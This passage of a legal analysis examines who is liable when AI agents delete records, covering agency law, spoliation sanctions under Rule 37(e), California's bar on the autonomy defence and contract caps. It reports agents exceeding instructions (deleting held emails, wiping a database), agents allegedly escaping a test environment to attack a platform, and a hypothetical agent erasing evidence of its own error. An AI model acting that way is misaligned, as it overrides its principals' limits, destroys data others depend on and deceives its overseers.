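US courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the common law. In an article on whether autonomous systems could become legal agents, Powell notes that the Restatement allows only a person to be a principal or an agent. A comment on section 1.04 describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". It adds that if a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user faces the same legal consequences as with any other faulty instrument.

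The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, treats contracts the same way. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract between their users even if no person knew what the programs did or reviewed the terms. The Act calls such a program an "electronic agent", but its official comments describe it as a tool of the person who employs it. The Act applies only to transactions between parties, so it does not cover the deletions discussed here, such as a firm emptying its own mailboxes. But it shows that legislatures have been willing to bind people to what their software did without their knowledge.

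The Restatement and the uniform act both leave room for change. The Restatement describes the law "at present". Kolt (2026) observes in *Governing AI Agents* that the Restatement cites a single article in support and omits earlier scholarship that reached the opposite conclusion. According to the comments on the uniform act, programs might come to act autonomously as well as automatically, and courts are free to adapt.

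Calling the agent a tool makes the deletion the user's act but does not establish that the user was at fault. This distinction weakens a more practical objection, which is that ordinary tools do not choose. A shredder destroys the papers someone feeds into it, while the brokerage's agent selected 40,000 emails by itself. But a driver whose brakes fail without warning was still driving the car, and may have done nothing wrong. Similarly, a court could treat the deletion as the brokerage's own act and still find that the firm had taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

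### The AI agent as if it were a legal agent

Some scholars think the comparison with tools no longer fits software that exercises discretion. Agency law has always dealt with helpers who choose how to do a job and sometimes choose badly, and its central concept is authority. A legal agent's actual authority covers what the principal asked for and what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier instead of the $75 postal service. Nobody expressly authorised the more expensive option, but the urgency makes the choice reasonable, so the assistant had implied authority.

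In the running example, the same test favours the brokerage. An assistant told to cut storage costs might reasonably delete duplicate files or old software installers. No assistant who knew the business would believe the instruction covered emails under a legal hold, so the deletion would fall outside the agent's authority. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the two arguments principals typically use to escape liability are that the agent acted outside its authority and that no agency relationship existed.

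On this reasoning, the deployer's defence gets stronger as the deletion gets more absurd. Kolt quotes another scholar's warning that operators could avoid liability by failing to control their programs. A human legal agent who exceeds their authority can be sued personally and can lose the job, and usually wants to avoid both. Desai and Riedl point out that software cannot consent to an agency relationship and does not fear these penalties, so they do not deter it. They conclude that AI agents are tools. They use agency law to identify problems for engineers to solve, chiefly by limiting the operations that other systems will accept from an agent.

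Other rules of agency law would apply to the brokerage even if the agent had no authority to delete anything. Under section 7.05 of the Restatement, a principal is liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling a legal agent. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) classes negligent hiring and supervision as primary liability, because they rest on what the principal did. Vicarious liability, by contrast, makes one person answer for another's wrong. Kolt suggests a comparable negligence rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents, but doubts that the usual limit of liability to foreseeable harm suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

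Under section 7.07, employers are also liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of employment. An employee leaves that scope only by pursuing an independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer, so disobeying an instruction is not enough by itself. The brokerage's AI agent deleted emails to save the brokerage money. If a clerk had done the same, the firm would almost certainly be liable for any tort the clerk committed.

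An AI agent may not be comparable to an employee, though. Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that a user who sets only a goal and leaves the means to the software resembles the client of an independent contractor, who generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. If the software abandons the goal, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for a substantial departure from the employer's business. In Yao's view, the user's liability then ends, and the developer is liable for a defective product.

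Deleting email is an obvious way to cut storage costs, so under Yao's scheme the brokerage's agent would count as a contractor. This classification would help an ordinary user of a finished product more than the brokerage, because Yao would place liability on the developer or deployer that left the software's capabilities unconstrained, and the brokerage did that when it handed over an administrator credential. The scheme also deals with harm to third parties under tort law, but hiring a contractor does not transfer a litigant's own duty to preserve evidence.

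### The AI agent as an independent actor

The remaining theory is that the humans are bystanders because the software, not a person, decided on the deletion and carried it out. The main difficulty, according to *Agentic AI Part II* by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, is that an AI agent is unlikely to count as a legal person, cannot pay a fine or damages, and cannot appear in court. Under this theory, someone who lost records would have no one to bring a claim against.

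The best-known case in which a company tried a similar defence is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. In fact, he had to apply before flying, and Air Canada refused the discount. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

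The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said Air Canada's argument in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Press reports have often attributed that phrase to the airline. Rivers rejected the argument, treated the chatbot as part of the website, and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its information accurate. The airline had to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

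The case is weaker authority than its fame suggests, because it was a Canadian small claim about what a chatbot told a customer, and it binds no US court. Its reasoning still applies to deletions by AI agents. Rivers held the airline liable for its own carelessness, so he did not need to decide what kind of thing a chatbot is.

*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a white paper by the law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay of Stanford that separates status (whether something is a legal person) from attribution (how the law assigns responsibility). Courts already attribute conduct and knowledge to corporations, which have no minds, so they can attribute an AI agent's conduct to a company without deciding whether the agent is a legal person.

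### When employees and contractors destroy evidence

Courts hearing spoliation motions have long dealt with companies that blame someone else for a deletion. In *GN Netcom v. Plantronics*, an antitrust case between two headset makers, Plantronics had promptly issued a legal hold, trained its staff and sent reminders, but a senior sales executive deleted many of his own emails and told colleagues to delete theirs. Plantronics argued that he had acted against its instructions. In 2016 the federal court in Delaware held that the company's efforts did not absolve it of responsibility for the actions of a member of its senior management. The court ordered Plantronics to pay a $3 million penalty plus costs, and told the jury that it could draw an adverse inference. An appeals court later ordered a new trial because the jury should have heard expert testimony on the extent of the deletions.

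Plantronics was held responsible for an executive's deletions even though he defied its express litigation hold, so a deployer is unlikely to avoid responsibility for deletions by software it set up itself just because a prompt prohibited them. The comparison is limited because the executive was a senior manager with a motive to protect his employer in the lawsuit, and attributing his act to Plantronics meant attributing his state of mind as well. An AI agent may have no state of mind to attribute, so a court could treat the deletion as the deployer's and still find no intent to deprive.

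Courts take a similar approach to contractors. The insurer whose software vendor accidentally deleted records was sanctioned for the loss. The records were the insurer's, and it chose who would look after them. But a contractor's mistake does not always count against the party that hired it. Rule 37(e) asks whether the party itself took reasonable steps, so a judge will look at how carefully it chose the contractor and what it did to check the work.

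A deployer whose AI agent deleted records against its instructions will probably lose if it argues that the deletion was not its own act. The instructions still matter as evidence that the deployer took reasonable steps, but they can also count against it. If the agent held an administrator credential, an instruction not to delete records shows that the deployer saw the danger and relied on the agent to avoid it.

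### California's bar on the autonomy defence

California has written part of this reasoning into statute. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, enacted by AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot use the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section expressly allows the defendant to raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation or foreseeability, and to present evidence of other people's comparative fault.

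Those exceptions address a complaint from business groups. In June 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) considered a version without them. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read that version as excluding all evidence about an automated system, even evidence about causation, foreseeability or comparative fault. The enacted statute names those three subjects. The committee cited *Moffatt* as an attempt to use the autonomy defence, but knew of no defendant who had used it successfully.

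The bar is therefore narrow. The law firm Baker Botts stresses that it does not create strict liability (liability without fault) and that a plaintiff must still prove the case. But it applies to a wide range of companies: the developer of the model, the company that customises it, the integrator that builds it into a product and the business that uses it, even if that business can see little of how the model works.

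In a California lawsuit over the lost records, the brokerage could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted alone. It could argue that nobody would have expected an agent told to cut storage costs to touch a mailbox under a hold, or that the supplier's product had skipped a confirmation step. Much of the evidence would be the same as for the barred argument, but foreseeability shifts the focus to what the brokerage knew.

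The section probably does not apply to a sanctions motion. The customer could point out that the lawsuit is an action against a defendant that used AI, and that losing the emails harmed the plaintiff. But the complaint alleges harm from the late execution of an order, which the agent did not cause. A motion is also a request made within an action, and lawyers do not usually call a response to a motion a defence. Finally, the section protects only plaintiffs, so if the customer's own AI agent had deleted evidence, the brokerage could not invoke the section. That gap would be odd in a rule meant to cover spoliation, which suggests that the legislature had claims for damages in mind.

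California Civil Code section 1714.46 hardly matters to a sanctions motion in federal court, because Rule 37(e) governs sanctions for lost electronically stored information and a state statute cannot change it. In California's state courts, section 2023.030 of the Code of Civil Procedure forbids sanctions, except in unusual circumstances, for electronic information lost through the routine, good-faith operation of a system. A deployer there would do better to argue that the loss came from the agent's routine operation than that the agent acted autonomously. Section 1714.46 would not bar the routine-operation argument even if it applied to the motion.

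### Regulators and the word "rogue"

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejected the theory that an AI agent is an independent actor at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would wonder what to do about the tool. He also said that where AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, calls his remarks the clearest message so far from an administration official on liability for autonomous agents.

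Ferguson's remarks state his own view, and Brinsa notes that no rule, statute or court decision backs them. They also fit some incidents better than others. The agent at PocketOS broke its written rules, so it did not simply do what it had been told. It did stay within the access it had, which in Brinsa's view determines how much damage an agent can do. Ferguson also does not think that suppliers are liable for every misuse. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from a case against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake reviews. He argued that the provider of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to break the law.

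In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, as a supplier, over what its own agents had done. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models left the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The state relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large. It wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose civil penalties. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices the state calls risky, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

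The suit is about intrusion and unsafe testing, so it offers little guidance on liability for lost records, but its approach to attribution is still useful. The state blames OpenAI for the company's own decisions to test models it knew to be dangerous, remove safeguards during the tests, monitor them poorly and reassure the public. It does not argue that OpenAI must answer for its agents as an employer answers for its staff. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which matters because section 1714.46 still lets defendants argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. The state has yet to prove these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

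### Contracts and liability caps

A regulator can choose whom to pursue, but a business that has lost its data usually starts with its contracts. In the PocketOS case, the rental firms had contracts with PocketOS, which had contracts with Cursor and Railway. PocketOS may have had no contract with Anthropic, since it used Anthropic's model through Cursor. Each company can most easily claim against the next one in the chain, though the contract between them may limit how much of the loss it can recover.

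Software suppliers' standard terms commonly disclaim any promise that the product will work without error, exclude compensation for lost data and profits, and cap any remaining liability at the fees the customer paid over a recent period, often twelve months. Under a twelve-month cap, a firm that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, whatever the data was worth. Large customers can negotiate higher caps or an indemnity, which is a promise to cover specified losses. Baker Botts advises companies to review these clauses in light of section 1714.46, because a deployer that can no longer defend itself by blaming the AI's autonomy may want a better right to recover from its supplier.

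Courts do not enforce every cap. In New York, a cap cannot limit a supplier's liability for gross negligence, a rule the state's highest court applied in 1992 to a company that monitored fire alarms. In California, section 1668 of the Civil Code prevents a party from contracting out of responsibility for wilful injury, and in 2025 the state's Supreme Court held that this covers caps as well as complete exclusions. In England, a business that relies on its own standard terms to limit liability for negligence must show that the limit is reasonable. These rules give a commercial customer little help against a supplier that was merely careless. PocketOS would need to show that letting one unconfirmed command erase a database and its backups was far worse than an ordinary design mistake.

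### Negligence

Someone without a contract, or with a bad one, may sue for negligence instead. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the loss. In most states, the economic loss rule generally prevents recovery in negligence for purely financial harm, such as a rental firm's loss of a weekend's bookings, particularly where a contract already divides the risks between the parties. The rule would not apply if erased data counted as damaged property, but US courts have disagreed on whether it does.

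If several companies were careless, a court has to divide the responsibility among them, which scholars call the problem of many hands. Kolt proposes two criteria: how well each company could have prevented the harm, and what resources it has to remedy it. Under existing comparative-fault rules, courts consider something close to the first criterion but not the second. In the PocketOS case, each party would blame the other two, since Railway could have required confirmation or stored the backups elsewhere, Cursor could have blocked destructive commands, and Crane could have kept the token out of a file the agent could read.

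### Suing over the loss of evidence itself

Deleting a record can also harm someone who needed it for a lawsuit, because they may lose the case without it. A minority of US states allow a separate claim for damages, under the tort of spoliation. Ohio recognises it only for wilful destruction meant to disrupt the plaintiff's case, which rules out accidental deletion. Illinois applies ordinary negligence. In *Boyd v. Travelers* (1995), an insurer's employees took a heater that had allegedly exploded and injured a worker, and then lost it. The Illinois Supreme Court allowed the worker to sue the insurer, but required proof that the insurer had a specific duty to keep the heater, arising for example from an agreement or a statute, and that with the heater the worker would have had a reasonable probability of winning the original case.

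California does not recognize a tort of spoliation. In *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center v. Superior Court* (1998), a child suing over injuries at birth claimed that the hospital had deliberately destroyed records, including the fetal monitoring strips. The state's Supreme Court refused to allow a separate claim, reasoning that a judge can already impose sanctions for spoliation in the original lawsuit and that a jury in a second one could only guess what the missing evidence would have shown. A year later the court extended the ruling to people outside the original lawsuit, even though those sanctions do not work against them. Courts of appeal then rejected claims for negligent spoliation too.

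Even in California, someone who promises to keep evidence may have to honour the promise. In *Cooper v. State Farm* (2009), an appeals court allowed a driver to sue the insurer that had agreed to keep a failed tyre and then disposed of it. A hosting company that knows nothing of a lawsuit probably has no duty to the litigants, but it may be liable if it agrees in writing to hold an agent log or a snapshot for them and then lets it expire.

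### European product liability

The revised EU Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats lost data as a kind of damage in its own right. It counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer cannot limit its liability by contract, so the liability caps that are important in the United States have no effect on these claims.

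The directive does little for businesses, however, because only natural persons can claim, and only for the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for professional purposes. A European family could bring a claim if an agent deleted its photographs, as happened to Nick Davidov, but PocketOS and the brokerage could not. According to the directive's recitals, someone who can restore data free of charge, for example from a backup, may have suffered no material loss. The family would also have to show that the agent was defective, which would be hard if it had merely followed a badly worded request.

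### Who may sue the brokerage, and whom it may sue

The customer already suing the brokerage has the strongest position, because they can seek sanctions without filing a new lawsuit. A separate spoliation claim would fail in California, and would also fail in Ohio unless someone at the firm had wanted the emails gone. In Illinois, the customer could argue that the hold and Rule 17a-4 gave the firm a duty to keep the records, but would also have to show that they would probably have won the case with the 1,500 missing emails or the lost time stamps.

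The other customers whose order records the agent overwrote have weaker claims. Some may have account agreements that promise accurate records, and the brokerage has probably broken that promise. But a customer whose orders went through correctly has lost nothing from the breach. The missing time stamps will hurt only those who later dispute an order. They may not discover the problem until then, so their claims might come years after the deletion.

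The brokerage can seek compensation from the agent's supplier and, if it has a contract with a separate model supplier, from that company too. Its losses would include the cost of recovering 4,500 emails from their recipients, its lawyers' fees and any payment the court orders. It probably could not recover a regulator's penalty, because the brokerage is responsible for meeting its duty under Rule 17a-4 no matter who deleted the emails. A liability cap or an exclusion for lost data might block most of the remaining claim.

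The brokerage's own conduct would also count against it, because it wrote the instruction, supplied the administrator credential, left the held mailboxes open and kept snapshots for only seven days. The supplier would say that the agent cut storage costs, as the firm had asked. In reply, the brokerage would need to show a specific failure by the supplier, such as a confirmation step that did not appear or a promise in the sales material that the agent never deletes without approval. It has a better chance with the order records than with the emails, because it can argue that a product that compresses records should preserve their time stamps, and that its instruction could not reasonably be read as asking the agent to discard them.

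## Intent to deprive and the severe sanctions

Even when a court treats an AI agent's deletion as the deployer's own act, the consequences in federal litigation depend mostly on the deployer's state of mind. A careless loss leads at most to curative measures under Rule 37(e)(1). The severe sanctions in Rule 37(e)(2) require a finding that the party acted with "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation".

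### The severe sanctions, and why negligence is not enough

Rule 37(e)(2) allows a judge to presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or to tell a jury that it may or must presume so. The judge may also dismiss the claimant's action or enter a default judgment, under which the defendant loses without a trial. The opponent does not have to prove prejudice separately, because the committee that drafted the rule reasoned that information a party destroyed to keep it from an opponent would probably have helped that opponent.

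Before 2015, several federal appeals courts allowed an adverse inference for mere negligence. The leading case was *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge Financial*, a 2002 decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states. Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Clarifies Spoliation Law in Hoffer v. Tellone* quotes the court's reason, that "each party should bear the risk of its own negligence". On this reasoning, it is fairer for a missing document to harm the party that lost it than the other party.

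The committee rejected *Residential Funding* by name, reasoning that carelessness, even gross negligence, is not evidence of what a lost document contained. Someone who loses an email by accident may have lost the best evidence for their own side, and an adverse inference could then give the opponent a stronger case than the email itself would have.

An early draft of the rule would have allowed an adverse inference instruction for "willful" conduct that caused substantial prejudice. Allman (2024) recounts in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific “Intent to Deprive” Requirement* that the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, persuaded the drafters to require a specific intent to deprive the opponent of evidence. The change matters because people often delete files on purpose without thinking of a lawsuit, and the final wording makes the instruction depend on why they deleted them.

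The rule covers only electronic information, so in the Second Circuit a brokerage could still face an adverse inference under *Residential Funding* if it carelessly shredded paper order tickets, but not if its AI agent carelessly erased the same tickets from a database.

### How courts infer intent

Few people admit to destroying evidence, so judges usually infer intent from circumstances. Hurwitz (2024), in *Jones v. Riot Hospitality Group*, upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit on that basis. Alyssa Jones, a former waitress, had sued a bar owner and his company for sex discrimination and other wrongs. She had deleted text messages and co-operated with her witnesses in deleting theirs, so her phone records suggested that she had abruptly stopped texting people she had been messaging almost daily. A forensic specialist could not confirm that every deletion was intentional, but the Ninth Circuit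 did not require that. According to Sidley, Hurwitz took intent to mean wilfully destroying evidence "with the purpose of avoiding its discovery". A court may consider when the deletions happened, what steps the party took, and whether it kept other messages from the same period, as Jones had.

Timing can be strong evidence of intent to deprive. eDiscovery Law's *FTC v. Noland (D. Ariz. Aug. 30, 2021)* describes a defendant who installed a messaging app with automatic deletion one day after learning that the FTC was investigating him. The judge treated the date as the most decisive fact and granted an adverse inference.

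Cases in which a party let a system delete evidence are more useful precedents for AI agents than cases in which people took deliberate steps to delete it. The Eleventh Circuit (2023) considered such a case in *Skanska v. Bagelheads*, after Hurricane Sally drove barges belonging to Skanska, a construction company, into a bridge and other property in Florida. Skanska issued a legal hold about a month after the storm but did nothing to carry it out. It made no effort to collect phone data for at least seven months and kept wiping the phones of departing employees. Data from five of the thirteen relevant employees' phones was lost. Two phones went through the standard reset, one became inaccessible, one allegedly fell overboard, and one lost all its text messages in disputed circumstances.

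Skanska admitted that it was probably negligent, but argued that bad faith required an affirmative act. The appeals court disagreed, because Rule 37(e) refers to a failure to take reasonable steps. It upheld two adverse inferences and an award of costs. Before checking whether the phone data still existed, Skanska had also told the trial court that no relevant documents had been destroyed. Still, the judges called intent a "close question" and thought it plausible that the company had been only grossly negligent. They upheld the finding partly because appeals courts defer to trial judges on facts, so a trial judge who decided the other way would probably have been upheld too.

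Inaction looks worse after repeated warnings. In *United States v. Stratics Networks*, a case about debt relief marketing, the evidence included recordings of sales calls stored with Amazon Web Services. *Not Meeting The Duty to Preserve Can Be the Intent to Deprive* (Gilliland, 2026) gives the timeline. The defendants had known since November 2023 that their account was overdue, and they received at least seven notices. They did not pay the bill, and they did not mention the problem when they met the other side to discuss preserving evidence. Amazon closed the account and deleted the data on 22 January 2025, almost two years into the lawsuit. The defendants later told the court that they had lost access in 2022.

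In February 2026 Magistrate Judge Karen Crawford recommended that the district judge find intent and instruct the jury that it must presume the recordings were unfavourable. The defendants had preserved call scripts and pre-recorded messages, which she thought were probably less damaging than the live calls. As a recommendation, her ruling is weaker authority than *Skanska*, but its facts are closer to an AI agent's deletion because the defendants neither ran the deletion nor chose its date.

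An Illinois court went further and found intent to deprive based on a failure to act. Cincinnati, the insurer mentioned earlier for its automatic deletion, had never issued a hold to suspend deletion for most of the policies in dispute, although litigation over coverage had begun in 2012. Cincinnati argued that it had saved the important emails to its claims system. Morgan Lewis reports that the court rejected this argument because the employees' inboxes no longer existed and nobody could check what else they had held.

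Two courts responded differently to Google's deletion of internal chats. From 2008 Google deleted many of its employees' chat messages after 24 hours, and it kept doing so for years after litigation began. In Epic Games's lawsuit over Google's app store, Judge James Donato held an evidentiary hearing and found that Google had wilfully failed to preserve relevant chats, as the Northern District of California (2024) later summarised. He told the jury that it could infer that the deleted messages would have been unfavourable to Google, according to The Blaze's *Never seen anything so egregious*, but he declined to end the case over the deletions. Epic won, and McKeown (2025), in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, affirmed the verdict. In the Justice Department's case about Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta imposed no sanctions, though he did not clear Google of intending to hide the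 chats. PYMNTS explains that he had enough evidence of an antitrust violation without them.

Several states suing Google over advertising technology alleged in a January 2025 motion that the company had told staff to use disappearing chats because nobody would preserve them for future litigation (quoted in Edelman, *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*). If so, using disappearing chats was evidence of intent. A deployer could face the same argument over how it configured an AI agent.

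### When the evidence falls short

Meta's lawsuit against BrandTotal, a company that collected data from Meta's platforms, shows the difference between overlooking a system that deletes evidence and using it to destroy evidence. BrandTotal had a debugging log that erased its contents every 30 days. Some developers knew that the log received users' access credentials, which were central to the case, but nobody switched off the deletion for more than a year after Meta sued. According to Sidley, the judge thought it plausible that BrandTotal had preserved the obvious sources and overlooked this one. Because that was negligence, he refused an adverse inference under Rule 37(e)(2), but he ordered BrandTotal to pay 75% of the fees and costs of Meta's motion.

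He also planned to tell jurors that BrandTotal had failed in its duty to preserve the log, and that they could infer the log's contents were unfavourable if they found the failure intentional. He relied partly on the court's inherent authority, which he thought could support an instruction based on negligence. Since *Gregory v. State of Montana* in 2024, judges in the Ninth Circuit can no longer rely on inherent authority in this way, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana has confirmed. The part of his instruction that required jurors to find intent first would probably still be allowed.

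In the Second Circuit's *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), a man said that police in Yonkers, New York, had used a taser on him twice without justification. The taser was supposed to record a video each time, and an officer testified that one recording "had somehow been overwritten". The trial judge was not convinced that the missing video had ever existed. The officers had also openly testified that they used the taser twice, which made a cover-up seem unlikely. The appeals court upheld the judge's refusal to give an adverse inference instruction and held that acting negligently "or knowingly" does not satisfy the rule.

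That leaves a difficult distinction between knowing that a system will destroy evidence and wanting it to. The National Law Review criticizes some courts for still imposing severe sanctions on parties that were only grossly negligent. Logikcull's *For mere 'irresponsible behavior,' court reaches for Rule 37's heavy artillery* makes a similar criticism of a ruling against the trucking company ADM. The appeals court's doubts in *Skanska* suggest that this criticism has some merit. Judges sometimes infer intent when a company has no innocent explanation for extreme carelessness.

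### Who decides, and how much proof they need

The Second Circuit also held in *Hoffer* that the party seeking sanctions must prove intent by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Some trial judges in New York had required "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard, because the sanctions are serious. The appeals court reasoned that losing a civil case is not comparable to deportation or losing custody of a child, and that specific intent is already hard enough to prove. Its ruling binds only courts in its circuit. In Washington, D.C., a judge needs clear and convincing evidence to end a case for misconduct under a 1995 appeals ruling on inherent authority, which lawyers still cite in disputes over lost data.

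Courts also disagree about whether the judge or the jury should decide intent. Under *Hoffer*, the judge may decide it or leave it to the jury. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in 2023 that a jury should resolve a genuine dispute about bad faith, but that case concerned physical evidence and did not interpret Rule 37. Allman notes that other appeals courts have accepted letting juries decide in cases about electronic evidence. He cites an Illinois decision under which a jury is appropriate when a reasonable person could find either way. The jury must then find intent before it may draw the inference.

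A party accused of losing evidence may prefer that a judge, rather than a jury, rule on its culpability. In a 2026 case in the Eastern District of Michigan, a litigant named Mihm objected when a magistrate judge recommended waiting for a jury to decide whether Mihm was culpable for losing video footage. A deployer would have a similar worry, because jurors deciding whether it meant to destroy evidence would have to hear in detail how its agent destroyed it. They might punish the deployer's carelessness even if they found no intent.

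### The argument that an AI agent's deletion can never qualify

A deployer could argue that Rule 37(e)(2) never applies to deletion by an AI agent, because the rule requires the party's intent, software has no intent, and no person wanted the loss.

The rule requires intent by the party, but a company's intent comes from the people who work for it, and they can form it without deleting anything themselves. Allman describes how courts have judged a company's intent. In *Decker v. Target*, a judge found that Target had acted with intent because it had not properly instructed the employees who failed to keep the records. In *Moody v. CSX Transportation*, the "stunningly derelict" failures of several employees were enough to find intent. In a case against the drug company Actelion, the court did not find intent because whoever approved the deletion was "just as likely" to have been inattentive.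 None of these courts needed to find intent in the software that erased the data, and an AI agent's intent likewise does not matter if people at the deployer wanted the records lost.

The claim that software has no intent is more open to dispute. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School accept it for current AI systems in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), but they do not think it should free companies from liability. They propose that the law use objective standards. It could ascribe intentions to AI programs, for example by presuming that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or require reasonable care. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the program would be responsible in either case. Ayres and Balkin's main examples are defamation and copyright.

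Ayres and Balkin's proposal to presume that an AI agent intends the foreseeable results of its actions fits Rule 37(e)(2) badly. If a court applied that presumption to the brokerage's agent, which deleted 40,000 emails, it would severely sanction the brokerage for failing to prevent a foreseeable loss. That is close to the negligence standard the drafters rejected. An ascribed intention also doesn't justify an adverse inference, which depends on a person who hides a document believing something about its contents. A court could ascribe an intention to software that never processed the contents. Ayres and Balkin's alternative, a standard of reasonable care, already exists in Rule 37(e)(1).

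Whether any person wanted the loss is a question of fact that the judge or jury has to decide from the evidence. Skanska and the defendants in *Stratics* both denied wanting to lose anything. A company could easily support that denial after a true accident such as the PocketOS deletion, in which the company lost the data it needed to operate. It would have more to explain if an agent deleted emails and the loss did the company no harm but hurt its opponent a great deal. The argument that no person wanted the loss should therefore defeat most motions about accidental deletions, but it cannot exempt AI agents as a class.

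### Three deletions that existing cases can decide

A manager who expects a lawsuit and tells an AI agent to purge the files about it has the required intent, just as if the manager had asked a person to do it. The District of Delaware considered a similar request to a human contractor. Shortly before signing a letter of intent to sell her company, a founder emailed an IT vendor and asked it to copy the files on the "CEO drive" and then delete them from the company's system. The court granted part of the buyer's request for sanctions. An instruction to an AI agent would also be in writing, and its wording and date would probably be the main exhibits.

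The manager might write something vaguer, such as "clear out the old project folders". A court would then look at the factors from *Jones*, particularly the timing and whether the agent spared similar folders unrelated to the dispute. The manager's rank might matter as well. In *GN Netcom v. Plantronics*, the intent came from a senior executive. If a junior employee purged files to hide personal misconduct from the company, a court would have a weaker basis for finding that the company intended the deletion. The agent might also delete more than the manager asked. The manager's intent would cover the files named in the instruction, but the company could argue that it was only careless about the rest.

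If an administrator sets an agent to work on the mail system without thinking of the hold, and the lawyers who issued the hold do not know the agent exists, *Meta v. BrandTotal* supports a finding of negligence. So does a 2024 Ohio ruling summarised by Sidley, in which an experienced businessman failed to discover and disable automatic deletion on his phone. The court called him negligent but still granted sanctions.

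Large organisations can lose track of a hold in more complicated ways. ACEDS's *Why Every Litigator Should Read Staggers v. Medtronic* describes how a hold covering several employees of the medical device company Medtronic ended when the matter it was for ended. A two-year retention policy then began deleting their older data before anyone added them to the hold for the next case. In April 2026 the judge allowed curative measures for some of the losses, but not for those caused by an unusual data migration.

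A deployer's claim that it forgot to stop deletion becomes less believable over time. Skanska neglected its hold for at least seven months, and Cincinnati failed for years to suspend deletion. An AI agent can empty a mailbox in minutes, which leaves little time for the deployer's inaction to look deliberate. But an agent that deletes some email every night for a year, while the company answers requests for that email, resembles the automatic deletion in those cases much more closely.

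In the third situation, someone warns the company's lawyer that the AI agent ignores holds, and the lawyer leaves it running. The lawyer is the company's legal agent, so the lawyer's knowledge normally counts as the company's. The nearest precedent is *Stratics*, where Crawford relied on the defendants' knowledge that they might lose the recordings and that they had a duty to preserve them. Knowledge alone would not be enough in the Second Circuit after *Hoffer*, and the definition in *Jones* also requires a purpose. The false statements and selective preservation in *Stratics* make its result easier to defend than its reasoning.

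Much would therefore depend on how the lawyer responded to the warning, and why. If the lawyer passed it on and an engineer replied that the problem was fixed, the company was careless at worst. If an administrator could have removed the agent's access in five minutes, and the lawyer gives no reason for not asking, a judge could reasonably infer that the company was content to lose the emails. The inference would be stronger if the company had protected the mailboxes that helped its case. General knowledge that AI agents sometimes ignore instructions would be much weaker evidence of intent than a warning about this agent and this hold.

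### Two deletions without a precedent

An agent might also delete files to conceal its own error. For example, it might enter a customer's order at the wrong price and then erase the draft that shows how this happened. No court has ruled on such a deletion, so how one would rule is conjecture.

The wording of the rule favours the deployer because it requires an intent to keep information from another party in the litigation. Even if a court accepted that the agent was hiding something, it was hiding it from its user. A human employee who destroyed the draft to avoid being fired might not meet that requirement either, unless the employee also had the lawsuit in mind. The claimant's best reply is that the missing draft really was unfavourable to the deployer. If the lawsuit is about the wrong price, an agent that erased the evidence of its mistake removed what the claimant needed. Rule 37(e)(1)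 would let the claimant argue this to the jury, but the judge would not instruct the jury to presume it.

The deployer's conduct after discovering the concealment could be a separate problem. If a backup still existed when the deployer learned that the agent had erased the draft, and the deployer let the backup expire, the claimant could rely on the deployer's own intent.

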